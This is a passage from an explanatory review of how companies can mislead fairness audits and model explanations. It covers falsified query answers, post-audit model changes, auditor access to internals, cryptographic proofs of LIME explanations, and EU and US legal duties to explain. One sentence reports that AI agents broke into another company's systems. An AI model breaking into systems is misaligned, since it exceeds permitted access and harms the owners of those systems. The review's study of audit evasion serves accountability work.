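Suppose the provider wants to hide 10 percentage points of the gap in approval rates between two groups of equal size, $n$ is 400 and $N$ is 2,000. In an ordinary audit, it has to falsify 20 of 400 answers, or 5%. With hidden queries, the formula gives 309 of 2,000, or 15%, for a 95% chance of passing. Falsifying 5% of the larger set would take only 100 answers. The other 209 are a safety margin against an unlucky sample, and the formula overstates the margin needed. If approval rates are near 50%, a normal approximation gives a total of about 174 false answers, or 9%. The method does make false answers easier to catch, but probably by less than the paper's experiments suggest, because they use the formula's number as the number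 of answers the provider must falsify.

All these methods assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a provider that colludes with an auditor to manipulate the result.

### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer every query truthfully and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness it could add while keeping all of its audited answers. Let $M$ be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, $B$ the number of cases in the audit and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. The company can always widen the gap by at least

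$$\frac{M - B}{s_{\max}}.$$

For example, suppose a bank approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 refused men and refusing the 250 approved women, so $M = 450$. Even if the auditor picks the 100 most useful cases to check, the bank can add $350/500$, or 70 points, to the gap. If the audit must contain equal numbers of men and women and estimate the original gap to within 2 points, the bank can add 79 points, because some of the 100 cases must then be people whose decisions the bank would not reverse.

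This worst case assumes that the company can change any decision individually and that nobody checks again. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regressions or neural networks, it could add less unfairness than the bound allows. But for models flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. Repeated audits would help, as would a way to ensure that the company keeps using the audited model.

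### Data, code and weights

An auditor with access to the training data and code can recompute an explanation with the original feature values, draw the background data independently, and look for a separate detector or a training penalty that targets the explanation. The files may not show how many models or random seeds the provider tried and discarded, or whether the real service runs the same code. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 papers, described code audits as under-explored. The most common method, used in 30 of the papers, was automated collection of data from websites.

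An auditor who has the model's weights can run any query privately, so the provider cannot recognise it and change the answer. The auditor still has to compare the results with real decisions to confirm that the provider has handed over the model it actually uses.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much it helps auditors to see a model's internals. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor network and how many of the model's layers it could see. In one task, which used 1,500 small classifiers with five inputs each, the provider sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only predictions, it did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. When it could also see the model's raw score and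 all three hidden layers, the probability that it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average.

Queries can still have some use against manipulation. The simulated auditor judged each response separately, so it could not look for contradictions or compare two sources. The provider also revealed real internal values, though for the wrong input, and the study did not test forged values.

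Internal access mattered much less for estimating the gap in average predictions between two groups. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditor networks. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. Auditors should therefore ask for more queries if they want to measure unfairness and for internal access if they suspect false answers.

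Companies often resist giving auditors internal access because they want to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

### Cryptographic proofs of explanations

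Cryptography can let a provider prove that it uses the same model for everyone without revealing the model. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights but keeps them secret. For each applicant, it then sends the prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed both correctly from the committed weights. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

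The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and together these determine LIME's altered copies of the application. The bank therefore cannot rerun LIME until it gets a convenient result. The proof also avoids repeating the fit of LIME's linear model. If $\ell(w)$ is the fitting error (including the penalty that keeps the explanation short) for the reported weights $w$, the bank supplies a number $b$ that is provably no larger than the lowest possible error $\ell(w^*)$. Then

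$$\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) \;\le\; \ell(w) - b,$$

so a small right-hand side guarantees a nearly optimal fit. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the applicant needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. Larger models would probably take much longer.

Such a proof would stop the bouncer's trick, because the bank could no longer explain one model and decide with another. But it shows only that the bank followed the procedure. The bank could commit to Slack and colleagues' two-rule model, which hides its use of race from LIME, then run LIME as promised, get a weight of about zero for race and attach a valid proof.

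Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent this and suggest adding proofs of how the provider trained the model. Such proofs could show that the bank followed a declared training procedure, but somebody would still have to judge whether the procedure was designed to mislead. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) claim more broadly that methods which explain a finished model from its outputs cannot certify that it reaches its decisions fairly.

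### Legal duties to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

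A company would clearly breach this duty if it explained a different model from the one that made the decision. It might not breach the duty by choosing the most convenient of several accurate counterfactuals, because the court accepts counterfactual explanations and does not say which one a company must give. Disclosure to a court or an authority could matter more in practice, since it gives an independent party information that the applicant cannot see.

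Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Article 86 is separate from those duties, but it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, so its practical effect before those duties apply is uncertain. It does not prescribe an explanation method or a test of faithfulness.

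In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors the lender actually considered, so citing a decoy would break the rule. But the commentary also lets the lender choose whether to select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

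That choice can change the main reason. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history:

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for credit history | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 35 | 40 | income (15 points) |
| All applicants | 25 | 45 | credit history (15 points) |

Both reasons are accurate, and the lender may use either method. Since a notice can list several reasons, the choice of method matters most when many factors lowered the score.

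These laws therefore prohibit false explanations but allow some selective ones. Enforcing them also depends on someone discovering that an explanation is false, which nobody can do from a single letter. Laws against discrimination apply regardless of the explanation given, and an authority can enforce them by examining outcomes.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Companies have changed what outside auditors see. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited by Godinot and colleagues, Meta monitored the terms that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for fraudulent adverts. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent adverts it found, instead of screening all adverts systematically. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues describe large discrepancies between TikTok's data interface for researchers and its public service during the 2024 European elections,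 though these alone do not prove intent.

Neither case involves a feature-based explanation. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button for adverts comes closer. Le Merrer and Trédan cite research that found its explanations incomplete and potentially misleading, but the researchers mentioned deliberate concealment only as something a malicious provider could do. None of these is a documented case of a company deliberately manipulating a feature-based explanation in a deployed system. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such manipulation does not happen, because the people who receive these explanations usually have too little access to detect it.
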